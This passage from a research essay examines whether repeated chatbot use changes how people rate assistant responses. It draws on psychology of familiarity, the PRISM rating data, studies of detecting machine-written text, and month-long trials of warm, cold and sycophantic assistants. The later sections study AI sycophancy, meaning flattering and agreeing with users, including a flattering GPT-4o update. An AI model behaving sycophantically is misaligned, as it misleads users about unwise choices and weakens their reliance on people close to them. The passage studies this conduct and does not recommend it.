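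Boredom is harder to produce in the laboratory than growth in liking, though. Szpunar and colleagues cite some experiments in which boredom appeared after a few exposures and others in which it did not appear even after more than 80. In one series, liking for reproductions of artworks peaked at five exposures and then declined, but liking for nonsense syllables and photographs of men did not decline under the same procedure.

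Those experiments repeated individual items, whereas chatbot users see the same style in different responses. Martindale (1986) argues in *Aesthetic Evolution* that artists must make their work ever more novel and unpredictable to counter habituation, the decline in response to something met repeatedly. This may apply less to chatbots, because people go to art partly for novelty. Someone asking a chatbot about a sore knee mostly wants an answer, and may put up with a dull format for years if the answers are good.

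### Ease of reading mistaken for quality

Reber and colleagues trace much of the mere-exposure effect to processing fluency, which is how easily someone perceives or understands something. They argue that this ease feels pleasant and that people mistake the pleasure for a reaction to the thing itself. Repetition makes things easier to process, but symmetry, strong contrast and helpful context do too, so fluency can increase liking even at first sight.

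In one of their experiments, participants saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, the researchers flashed an outline too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. Matching words, such as "dog" before a picture of a dog, also made people like the picture more. In another version, the researchers played background music and told some participants that it might influence their feelings about the pictures. Matching words no longer made these participants like the pictures more, presumably because they attributed their pleasure to the music.

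Raters who know why a response feels easy to read may be able to discount that feeling. If daily users favour bullets because a familiar layout is easier to read, telling them this should weaken the preference. The explanation should make less difference if they favour bullets because they can find the advice faster, since bullets would still save them time.

Fluency effects may also fade when people take their time. Reber and Schwarz showed people circles that stood out strongly or weakly from the background. People found the high-contrast circles prettier when they appeared briefly, but contrast had no effect when people had ten seconds to look. Most raters spend longer than that on a response. On Compar:IA, bold type likewise mattered less in longer conversations. But ten seconds is enough to see any circle clearly, whereas a long response in an awkward layout stays awkward to read throughout,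 so slow reading may not remove the advantage of familiar formatting.

The best evidence that familiarity can extend to a style comes from Gordon and Holyoak (1983). They showed people strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules. Participants then liked new strings that followed the rules more than new strings that broke them. In a second experiment, people liked complex visual patterns more the closer the patterns were to a standard they had learned. Other researchers have found the same for short melodies. A chatbot user likewise sees new responses that share regularities, such as a bold phrase at the start of each list item.

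People's liking for familiar patterns may depend on the setting in which they learned them. Reber and colleagues describe experiments by Newell and Bright in which people preferred rule-following strings only when the test conditions matched the learning conditions. When the conditions changed, people could still identify which strings followed the rules. A contractor who uses a chatbot on a phone at home and rates responses at work, in a tool with a different layout, might therefore recognise the chatbot's style without favouring it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who read responses in a chat window, are more likely to keep their preference.

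Participants had no use for the letter strings, but people use a chatbot's responses to decide what to do. If they care about the content, a small pleasure from fluency may affect which response they prefer only when two are otherwise about equally good. That could still matter in training, because a reward model learns from many such comparisons.

### The typical answer

People also tend to prefer typical members of a category. Reber and colleagues cite studies that found this for colour patches, furniture, watches, birds and faces. In one experiment, participants studied dot patterns that were all variations on a prototype they weren't shown. Later they preferred the prototype to other new patterns, and sensors on their faces picked up more activity in the muscles used for smiling when they saw it. They also falsely remembered having seen it before. Reber and colleagues think typical things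 are pleasing because they are easy to process.

Daily users of chatbots see hundreds of responses and could form a similar prototype. The bulleted response about the knee would be close to it, and so would seem more right than the two paragraphs. A rater could find the list more natural without having any belief about how assistants should write.

A rater's judgment depends heavily on the category they have in mind. Someone who reads the response as a chatbot answer may compare it with other chatbot answers, while someone who reads it as medical advice may compare it with what doctors and physiotherapists say. People new to chatbots also have prototypes of advice, so familiarity shapes their choices just as much. Developers often train models on text from other models, which makes assistants resemble one another, so a user who switches between several could still form one prototype.

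Experience can reduce the preference for what is typical. Reber and colleagues mention a study in which novices preferred typical chord progressions and experts did not. If heavy chatbot users resemble musical experts, they might prefer responses that depart from the usual style. But they might just as easily resemble people who listen to the radio all day and know what songs sound like without being experts.

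In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) apply these ideas to text written by language models. They argue that such models produce conventional writing because training rewards likely continuations and broadly popular responses. To test this, they had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each of ten flash fiction competition entries, then asked people which story in each pair was kitschier without revealing who wrote which. In the main study, 101 participants chose the GPT-4o story 59.5% of the time, but the result depended heavily on what they meant by kitsch. Those who defined it as emotionally charged writing chose the GPT-4o story 85.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who defined it as easy reading and 31.8% for those who thought it meant bad art.

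Participants also generally enjoyed the GPT-4o stories more. So people can like writing that they recognise as conventional, and a rater's preference label would record only that they liked it. But Klinge and colleagues compared types of story rather than types of reader, so their results do not show that using chatbots makes people enjoy this writing more.

### What raters compare a response with

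A rater's judgment of a response may also depend on the other responses they have in mind. Mrkva and Van Boven compared earlier experiments in which people saw Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's average liking for these characters was 0.77 when the others in the slideshow appeared three times, but only −0.02 when some of the others appeared 243 times. Because these figures come from different experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven then varied relative and absolute exposure independently. People's liking for an item was affected by how often they saw it relative to the other items, but the absolute number of showings had no significant effect.

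One hypothesis is that frequent items are more salient, meaning they stand out more, and that salience makes people like things more. Salience should also make opinions more extreme, which can cancel the gain for things people dislike. For a person whose assistant mixes lists and paragraphs, the more common format should benefit. But if the assistant has always used lists, they have nothing to stand out against. A response in plain paragraphs would then be the salient one, and users might have stronger opinions about it, whether favourable or not.

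In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Helson proposed a more general theory, that people judge things against an internal reference point formed by past and present experience. He called this point the *adaptation level*. After lifting heavy weights, for example, a person finds a medium weight light. Helson calculated the level as a weighted geometric mean of those experiences. If someone has seen responses of quality 4 and 9, and both count equally, the adaptation level is √(4 × 9) = 6, so a response of quality 6 seems neutral. After a year of mostly excellent responses, the level is closer to 9 and the same response seems poor.

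A higher adaptation level makes the rater stricter without changing which of two responses they prefer. If a response of quality q has a perceived quality of log q − log AL, where AL is the adaptation level, then the difference in perceived quality between responses A and B is log q(A) − log q(B). The adaptation level cancels out, as the worth of the knee advice did earlier.

Conventions may behave differently, because people often want the right amount of them, not as much as possible. Suppose two responses have cheerfulness 2 and 6 on a scale of 10, and a rater prefers whichever is closer to their adaptation level, the amount that seems normal to them. A newcomer with an adaptation level of 3 picks the plainer response. After months with a cheerful assistant, the level has risen to 5 and the same person picks the more cheerful one. Adaptation has then changed w, which would show up in side-by-side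 choices.

In Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory*, from the 1960s, a person's judgment of an item depends on the whole set of items they compare it with. The item's range value is how far it lies between the worst and best in the set, and its frequency value is the share of the other items that it is better than. In the simplest version, the judgment is the average of the two. Suppose a rater judges a response of quality 6 and has also seen responses of quality 2, 4, 8 and 10. The response lies halfway along the range and is better than two of the other four, so both values are 0.5, which gives a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

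If assistants improve and the other responses have qualities 2, 8, 9 and 10, the range value is still 0.5, but the frequency value drops to 0.25 and the score falls to 3.25. If the response of quality 2 also disappears, the response of quality 6 becomes the worst in the set and scores 1. Raters can therefore score an unchanged response much lower because bad responses have become rare. Better responses still score higher than worse ones, so choices between two responses need not change. Chen and colleagues found this combination in the Arena votes, although other explanations fit it too.

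Parducci's experiments controlled everything people compared, but nobody knows which responses a rater compares with the one on the screen. They might be responses from the rater's own chatbot, in the current batch, or from the last few minutes. If the batch matters most, daily use outside the task would have little effect, and the developer's choice of models to test would have a large effect.

In 1980 the marketing researcher Richard Oliver proposed that a customer's satisfaction depends on what they expected and how much better or worse the product was, an idea now known as *expectation-confirmation theory*. In a simple version, satisfaction is aE + b(P − E), where E is the expected quality, P is the quality the customer perceives, and a and b are weights. Raising expectations by one point changes satisfaction by a − b, so the customer becomes less satisfied with the same product only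 if b is larger than a. In that case, the less favorable comparison lowers satisfaction more than the higher expectation itself raises it.

This theory applies most directly to chatbots, because Oliver was writing about products that people choose and use. It also doesn't require exposure to chatbots, since news reports may lead someone who has never used one to expect a great deal. That person may be harder to please than a daily user who knows the limits. The theory fits paid raters less well, since they judge responses to other people's requests. With style, people may just want a response to match their expectations, as they did in the customer-service experiment.

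### Predictions for raters

Applying these theories to raters goes well beyond the evidence for them. The table shows what each theory would predict if the content of responses stayed the same and no disappointment came with the convention. A break from chatbots should be especially useful for telling the theories apart. The mere-exposure effect is stronger when time passes before the rating, so a few weeks away should do little to reduce liking. Over the same period, boredom should wear off and an adaptation level should drift towards whatever the person reads instead.

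| Account | Weight on a familiar convention | Acceptance threshold | Effect of heavy use | Effect of a break from use | Response to an unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Rises | Unchanged, but familiar responses pass more easily | Gains shrink and may stop early | Little loss of liking | Wariness at first, which fades |
| Exposure with boredom | Rises, then falls | Unchanged, but tiresome responses fail more often | Liking falls, soonest for conventions people notice | Liking recovers | Wariness in newcomers, relief in bored users |
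| Processing fluency | Rises if practice makes the convention easier to read | Unchanged, but easy responses pass more often | Gains level off | Small loss as practice fades | Lower ratings, unless raters know why it feels harder |
| Typicality | Rises as the convention becomes typical | Unchanged, but odd responses fail more often | Stronger preference for the typical, possibly reversed in experts | Little change | Lower ratings because it seems odd |
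| Adaptation level | Changes only if raters want a particular amount of it | Rises as the usual quality improves | Stricter, if the responses are good | Drifts towards what the person reads instead | Seems more extreme than it would to a newcomer |
| Range-frequency | Little change | Rises as poor responses become rare | Depends on the mix of responses, not how many | Depends on which responses the rater still remembers | Depends on its rank among remembered responses |
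| Expectation confirmation | Rises if raters expect the convention | Rises with expectations, if disappointment outweighs reputation | Depends on whether use raises or lowers expectations | Little change until the next experience | Lower if it breaks an expectation, higher if it beats one |

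## Do heavy chatbot users judge responses differently from light users?

The theories of familiarity disagree about how heavy chatbot use affects raters. The quickest way to test them is to compare heavy users with people who hardly use chatbots, but few researchers have done this with raters of assistant responses. The largest comparison, of people who rated chatbots in late 2023, tested a narrower question than whether heavy users like different conventions. Other researchers have asked whether heavy users can recognise machine writing, and whether readers enjoy it.

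### What people rewarded in late 2023

PRISM is a public dataset of conversations that crowdworkers from many countries had with 21 language models. Participants first described how familiar they were with such models and what they wanted from them. Each then held several conversations, in which up to four models answered the opening prompt and the participant scored every response from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the scores that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses.

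The researchers compared each response only with others that the same person had scored for the same prompt, so generous scorers and easy questions don't skew the results. They also adjusted for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how many points higher or lower a response scored when it had one standard deviation more of a feature, with the other measured features held equal.

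| Feature of the response | Change in score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists, headings and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repeated text) | +1.58 |
| Upbeat wording | +0.19 |
| Praise or validation, such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases, such as "it is important to note" | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers, such as "as an AI language model" | −2.14 |

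These effects are small. The best and worst responses in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, so even length explains only a little of any one judgment. People probably also valued length more than they would today, because half the responses had 57 words or fewer and a length limit cut off about 13% mid-sentence.

The caution phrases include stock advice such as seeking professional help, which is closer to the softened advice in the knee example than to the expressions of doubt that earlier researchers studied. People neither rewarded nor penalised these phrases. Cheerfulness also made almost no difference, although Arena found that voters strongly favoured a positive tone. The adjustment for models may explain part of this discrepancy. If a model is always cheerful, its cheerfulness counts as part of its overall appeal, and the table shows only the effect of being more cheerful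 than is usual for that model.

The penalty for refusals covers both the stock wording and the lack of an answer. It was 1.2 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may think it reasonable for a machine to decline to take sides.

Length also seems to have affected how factual and informative people thought a response was. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening response on both qualities. They gave higher ratings when it was longer than its rivals, but the density of numbers and names, Chen and colleagues' rough measure of information, made almost no difference. A rater can therefore sincerely report choosing the more informative response when it seemed informative because of its length.

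### Stated priorities and experience

Before talking to any model, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that a model be factual, safe, creative, helpful and so on. Chen and colleagues matched seven of these qualities with one measurable feature each, and checked whether people who cared more about a quality gave more weight to its feature. On average they did so by only 0.09 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' stated priorities also did not predict who would reward length, lists or refusals, which the survey had not asked about.

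Part of the problem was the choice of features. People who cared about a quality tended to give higher scores to models that other participants had found strong on it. Their own comments were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. A survey asking heavy and light users whether they value "clarity" would therefore probably miss a difference in their taste for bullets, and researchers would do better to ask about bullets.

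Chen and colleagues compared people with different levels of experience only on how well their stated priorities matched their scores. The match did not differ significantly between weekly and less frequent users of language models, or between people who called themselves very familiar with the models and those who said they were unfamiliar. The comparison was unlikely to detect a small difference, because only about 10% of participants were unfamiliar with language models, and the margin of error for the difference between them and the very familiar was about five times the size of the average match.

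In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which of two responses a person would score higher, and it was right for 65.8% of pairs. When they let the weight on each feature vary with a person's demographics and experience of AI, accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points, probably because the extra detail led the model to fit chance patterns. So experience did not have a large and consistent effect on what people rewarded. But the test combined experience with demographics, and it could have missed a modest effect on a single convention.

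People's tastes differed in lasting ways. The average participant gave lists and headings a weight of 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 2 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in six would mark lists down. Most participants had only about six conversations, so individual estimates were too noisy to identify those people. Comparing groups does not require individual estimates, so researchers could use the same data to estimate the weight on lists, or on stock refusals, separately for weekly users and everyone else. Chen and colleagues did not report that comparison.

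A comparison of heavy and light users in PRISM would have covered only new habits, because ChatGPT was about a year old when participants gave their scores. Many of today's raters have used chatbots for several years.

### Recognising machine writing

Heavy users may also differ in how well they recognise an assistant's style. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of 300 English non-fiction articles. Half of the articles came from American publications, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers received no training and were not told which answers were right.

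The researchers first asked five people to judge whether each of 60 articles was written by a human or a machine. Four of them either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four labelled 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, who did about as well. Together, the five frequent users identified 93% of the machine articles in this batch and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once.

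The less experienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of machine writing. The frequent chatbot users recognised particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed that human journalists repeatedly write "says" where a model uses "notes" or "explains".

Some of this knowledge seems specific to the assistants people are familiar with. One of the five, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, caught 97% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 80% of those by Claude, and mistook 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch for machine writing. Others who were new to Claude had no such trouble. Another of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, after doing well on earlier ones.

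Frequent AI use doesn't always make people better at recognizing machine-written text. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 keen readers to compare human and machine translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. For each of two books, a reader read both English versions of an excerpt of about 8,000 words and guessed which was the machine translation. They were right in 17 of 30 cases, no better than chance, and frequent AI users did no better than the rest.

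That comparison involves few people, but it rules out an advantage as large as the one Russell and colleagues found. Nine of the 15 readers said they used AI often or always, and they made 18 of the 30 guesses. If they had been right 93% of the time, they would have made about one mistake, and the other six readers would have had to get all 12 of their guesses wrong to produce the 13 errors that occurred.

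The machine translations were probably harder to spot than the articles. A translation has to follow the original, which leaves a model less room for the phrases it overuses, and Ferstler and colleagues had AI agents review and revise each translation. In a small follow-up with translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, where the machine versions were often clumsier, four of five readers correctly identified the machine translation. Readers of the English versions also relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as that it uses a lot of dashes and avoids swearing, and when they did, they were right half the time.

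What people use chatbots for may also matter. Seven of the 15 readers used AI for writing or editing, but the freelancers whom Russell and colleagues selected did a great deal of such work. An editor has to notice the wording of a response, while someone asking about a sore knee can ignore it. People in the piano-tone experiment also responded differently to repetition depending on whether they were attending to the tones. Paid raters read assistants' responses closely for hours, so they may be more like editors than like ordinary daily users.

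Russell and colleagues did not ask their freelancers which articles were better. Their detection results therefore don't show whether a rater who spots a familiar pattern finds it reassuring, tiresome or irrelevant.

### What readers say and what they choose

Experts on language models often complain about how the models write. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the patterns they complain about, the use of "rather than" to say what something is not before or after saying what it is. In papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, the pattern appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026, when many authors probably had help from a model. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol used the phrase in every paper the researchers had it write. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it no more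 than human authors did in 2019, so the habit is fairly new.

Two of the researchers then read 1,000 uses of the phrase in context, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked those that annoyed them. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They seldom agreed on which ones, yet about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed each of them.

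In a sample of 200 of the 2026 papers, the phrase appeared about eight times per paper. If each use has a one in ten chance of annoying a reader, independently of the others, 57% of papers would contain at least one annoying use (1 − 0.9⁸). A rater who compares two short responses might see the phrase once or not at all, and would rarely have any reason to object to it.

Zamaraeva and colleagues found that human and language-model judges in public preference datasets favour responses that contain the phrase, as do open reward models. They suspect that the phrase looks careful and honest in a single response and becomes a problem only when a reader sees it repeatedly. Their evidence is mixed, though, because when they tested three stages of Tülu 3, an open model, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before it.

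This study cannot show that heavy users are more easily annoyed, because both readers use language models in their own writing and there were no light users to compare them with. Both readers also expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. Labelling may have made them more sensitive, and one reported noticing such changes over time. If labelling a few hundred examples can make a reader more sensitive, rating batches of responses could presumably do the same to a rater.

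People in the same field can also like machine-revised prose. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took 3,000 passages from papers published before ChatGPT and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to improve them, using the sort of prompts that colleagues and students said they used. Twenty experts rated original and revised passages for clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement. Overall, they found the revised versions more understandable and more exciting, but they also expressed negative attitudes towards language models in their comments.

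The two results are compatible. GPT-3.5-turbo is older than the models that overuse "rather than", and it was revising passages that people had written. Miletić and Falk also describe their reading study as a pilot. Still, if they had only collected opinions about language models, they would have expected the revised passages to do badly.

The literary readers knew that one of the two translations was by a machine, but not which. Twelve of the 15 said afterwards that they had expected the machine translations to be worse or easier to detect. After reading the whole excerpt, the readers chose the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance. When they compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they clearly preferred the human version, choosing it in 522 of 772 cases. For one novel, though, they chose the machine version in 88% of the passages.

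Many readers think worse of machine writing in general than of particular examples. A rater who says that bullets and cheerful openings are tiresome may still reward them when comparing responses. The complaint can still be sincere, because it may describe an irritation that builds up over weeks of reading, which a single comparison can't measure.

### Disliking the style or disliking the machine

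The translation study also suggests that some complaints about machine style may be about machines rather than their style. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers believed that the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine's version.

Readers may assume that a person wrote the translation they think is better. They may also suspect early on, perhaps because of a dash, that AI wrote one version, and enjoy that version less from then on. Hiding the author's identity does not separate these explanations, because readers guess who wrote each version. To separate them, researchers have to control what readers believe about who wrote a text while keeping the text the same.

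Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, tested how authorship labels affect people's preferences. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that keeps the story constant by retelling one trivial incident on a Paris bus in 99 styles. People compared Queneau's versions with GPT-4's. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels that presented Queneau's text as the AI's. The labels shifted people's choices by about 14 percentage points towards the version presented as human. The words were the same under either label, so a dislike of the style cannot explain the shift.

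If heavy users penalise a bulleted article more than light users do, they may have grown tired of bullets, or they may be better at recognising the article as machine-written and mark it down for that reason. In the second case, their taste in formatting would not have changed.

A general dislike of machine writing matters less when people compare assistant responses, because they know a machine wrote both and mark both down equally. It could still affect their choice if one response sounds more like a typical chatbot than the other.

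Experiments with articles, novels and research papers are an uncertain guide to how people rate chatbots, because readers of a novel may feel cheated to learn that a machine translated it, while someone who asks a chatbot about a sore knee already expects a machine to answer. A clean comparison would show heavy and light users the same two responses, differing only in the convention being tested, and tell both groups that a machine wrote them.

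### Why a gap between heavy and light users proves little

A difference between heavy and light users' judgments would not show that chatbot use had changed anyone, because people decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people like bulleted lists. Because chatbots give answers in lists, 60% of the people who like lists become daily users, compared with 30% of the others. Of the 450 daily users, 300 like lists, or 67%. Of the 550 other people, 200 like lists, or 36%. The gap is about 30 percentage points even though nobody's taste has changed.

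This kind of selection can even hide a change in the opposite direction. Suppose daily use makes a fifth of the list-lovers tire of lists, so only 240 of the 450 daily users still like them. That is 53%, still well above 36%. A researcher would conclude that heavy use goes with a liking for lists, when it actually reduced that liking.

Users also choose between assistants, so someone who likes plain paragraphs may settle on an assistant that writes them and then read thousands of plain responses. A study that counted how many responses such users had read in each style would find that they prefer the style they have seen most, as the mere exposure effect predicts, even though the preference came first.

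Age, work and education may also explain some of the differences between heavy and light users' ratings. Heavy users are younger on average, and people who grew up reading web pages may find lists more natural than people who grew up with letters and newspapers. Programmers read documentation full of lists and code blocks whether or not they use a chatbot. The freelancers who were good at detecting machine-written articles had been chosen for their experience with writing and editing, so their skill may come from years of attention to prose as much as from exposure to ChatGPT. Education could affect ratings if people with more practice at reading long texts depend less on formatting.

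Researchers can adjust for age, occupation and schooling if they record them, but they can't adjust in the same way for the taste that led someone to use a chatbot, because by the time of the comparison they can measure only the person's current taste. It would help to record what each person preferred before the habit began, or to follow the same people over time, as another team did when it re-recruited some of the PRISM participants two years later.

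## What happens to people's ratings over weeks of chatbot use?

In 2025 and 2026, several teams randomly assigned people to assistants and followed them over time. Random assignment gave the groups much the same mix of tastes at the start. Most of the teams were studying loneliness and emotional dependence, so they asked more about friendship than about what makes a good response. But they also recorded how people's opinions of an assistant changed as they got used to it.

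### A month with a warm or a cold assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an assistant behaved like a friend, which they call relationship-seeking. This behaviour includes joking, showing emotion, claiming to have had human experiences and taking a personal interest in the user. It is much more than a cheerful opening, though both make an assistant sound friendly.

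The researchers adjusted the friendliness of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with a steering vector, which is a list of numbers they added to the values the model computes as it processes text. They derived the list from pairs of friendly and detached responses, so adding it made the model friendlier and subtracting it made the model more detached. They multiplied the list by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to make five versions of the assistant, from coldest to warmest.

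Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. Participants talked to their assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation they rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the last session, and dropout did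 not differ between the groups. The twenty conversations took two or three hours in total, which is how long a heavy user might talk to a chatbot in a week.

Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation, and about 87% of them returned for a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions of the assistant, but did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or twenty. Differences between the two studies' results could therefore reflect differences between their participants.

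In the first session, participants rated the warm assistants (0.5 and 1) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm assistants fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, which adds up to about 3 and nearly 4 points over the 19 intervals. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from rising ratings of the cold assistants. These estimates assume that ratings changed at a steady rate, so they can't show whether the trend was slowing by the end.

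The table shows how the warm and cold assistants compared on four of the questions.

| What participants rated (0–100) | Average lead of warm over cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the lead |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, faster with warm assistants |
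| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, faster with warm assistants |

The version with warmth set to 0.5 was the most engaging, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, so ordinary assistants are already close to the most popular setting.

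### Why the warm assistant lost its lead

Ratings of the cold assistants rose over time, as mere exposure predicts, while ratings of the warm assistants fell, as boredom predicts. Neither theory alone explains both trends, and combining them requires a reason why warmth would lose its appeal faster than reserve. One possible reason comes from the piano-tone experiment, in which attentive listeners gained little from repetition. An assistant that claims to share your feelings is hard to ignore, while a detached one may seem odd at first and then unremarkable.

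Adaptation-level theory explains both trends as a shift in expectations. Over a month, people come to expect the amount of warmth their assistant shows, so a warm assistant's friendliness starts to seem ordinary and a cold one's reserve no longer seems chilly. This explanation works only if people judge warmth by how far it exceeds what they are used to. If they preferred whatever amount had become normal, ratings of both kinds of assistant should have risen.

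Expectations could also have affected the ratings. Many participants had probably used ordinary chatbots, which are fairly friendly, so the cold assistant may have disappointed them at first and then met the lower expectations they had formed by the second week. The warm one may have led people to expect a friendship it could not provide, which would explain why they felt less understood as the weeks passed.

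The two groups' ratings probably did not converge just because participants stopped thinking about them. Careless answers tend to drift towards the same part of the scale, which would bring the two groups together. But this should also have narrowed the gap in helpfulness ratings between people who talked about their feelings and people who debated policy. Over the same month, that gap widened by 0.28 points per session, as people who talked about their feelings found the assistant less and less helpful by comparison.

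Kirk and colleagues conclude that people came to enjoy a warm assistant less while their view of its usefulness stayed the same. The steady helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Participants found warm and cold assistants about equally helpful throughout, so warmth gave no advantage in helpfulness that could have faded.

The warm assistants' lead is a rough measure of w, the weight that people give to warmth. By this measure, exposure seems to lower w, the opposite of the central claim. The cold assistants' rise suggests that people can get used to a style they didn't care for at first. But no participant compared a familiar assistant with an unfamiliar one, so we don't know which they would have chosen after the month. Someone bored with a warm assistant might have welcomed a cold one, while someone who had adapted to warmth might have found the cold one colder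 than a newcomer would.

The steering vector affected the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users and flatter them, as well as its tone. On sycophancy tests, the model's score rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. People in the trial may therefore have partly gotten used to the model agreeing with them.

Other trials have had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people had seven five-minute chats over three weeks and felt less and less drawn to the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, people rated their chatbot as slightly more competent with each session, whether or not it adapted to them, but their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change.

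### Liking less and wanting more

Over the month-long trial, participants grew more attached to the assistant but enjoyed it less. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by how sad people felt when each week's conversations ended. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the assistant, so the increase may be partly a reaction to the trial ending.

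The researchers also used a test that didn't depend on self-reports, telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them choose between saying goodbye to the assistant and finishing the study immediately. Although saying goodbye took unpaid time, 44% did it. People who had talked to an assistant for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to one only once. On average, the warm assistants did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

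People who used a warm assistant for a month were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future than people who used a cold one, by about 6 points out of 100. A single conversation made no significant difference a month later.

People varied a lot around these averages. Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting the assistant, across all its versions. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the assistant more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Overall, liking rose for about six in ten people. These groups reflect only the direction of each trend, so some of the changes may be tiny.

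Ratings of how engaging each response is would not reflect the attachment of the 23%, and might even suggest that they were ready to stop using the chatbot, when their daily use would suggest the opposite. Developers who learn from both ratings and usage could therefore get conflicting signals from the same person.

### Three weeks of agreement

In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI suggested that people may enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial long enough to look for such a decline, although it focuses mainly on people's relationships with friends and family.

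The analysis covered 1,364 US adults, randomly assigned to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement would not always be good advice. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had instructions to support the user's views. Because models tend to flatter by default, a second step removed affirming language from the neutral assistant's responses.

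People didn't seem to tire of an assistant that agreed with them. Those who used the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the other assistants. Most of these ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, but people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one.

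In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the same kind of feeling declined. Perhaps a chatbot's claims to have feelings start to annoy users after a while, while its agreement does not become repetitive because it is always about their latest problem. This is only a guess, since the trials also used different models, countries and numbers of conversations.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assistant and from people close to them. Their preference for people was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted. It should have grown if it came from a habit that strengthens with repetition, so it looks more like an opinion people formed in the first few conversations.

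People who used the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood without effort makes people expect more from everyone else. This is the closest result in these trials to a rising acceptance threshold, but people were judging friends and family, not responses. The difference is also small, and the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory.

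In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three assistants, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was most useful. None of these 500 had spent three weeks with an assistant, so the result doesn't show whether long exposure makes people more or less likely to choose flattery.

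### Whether people turn to AI again

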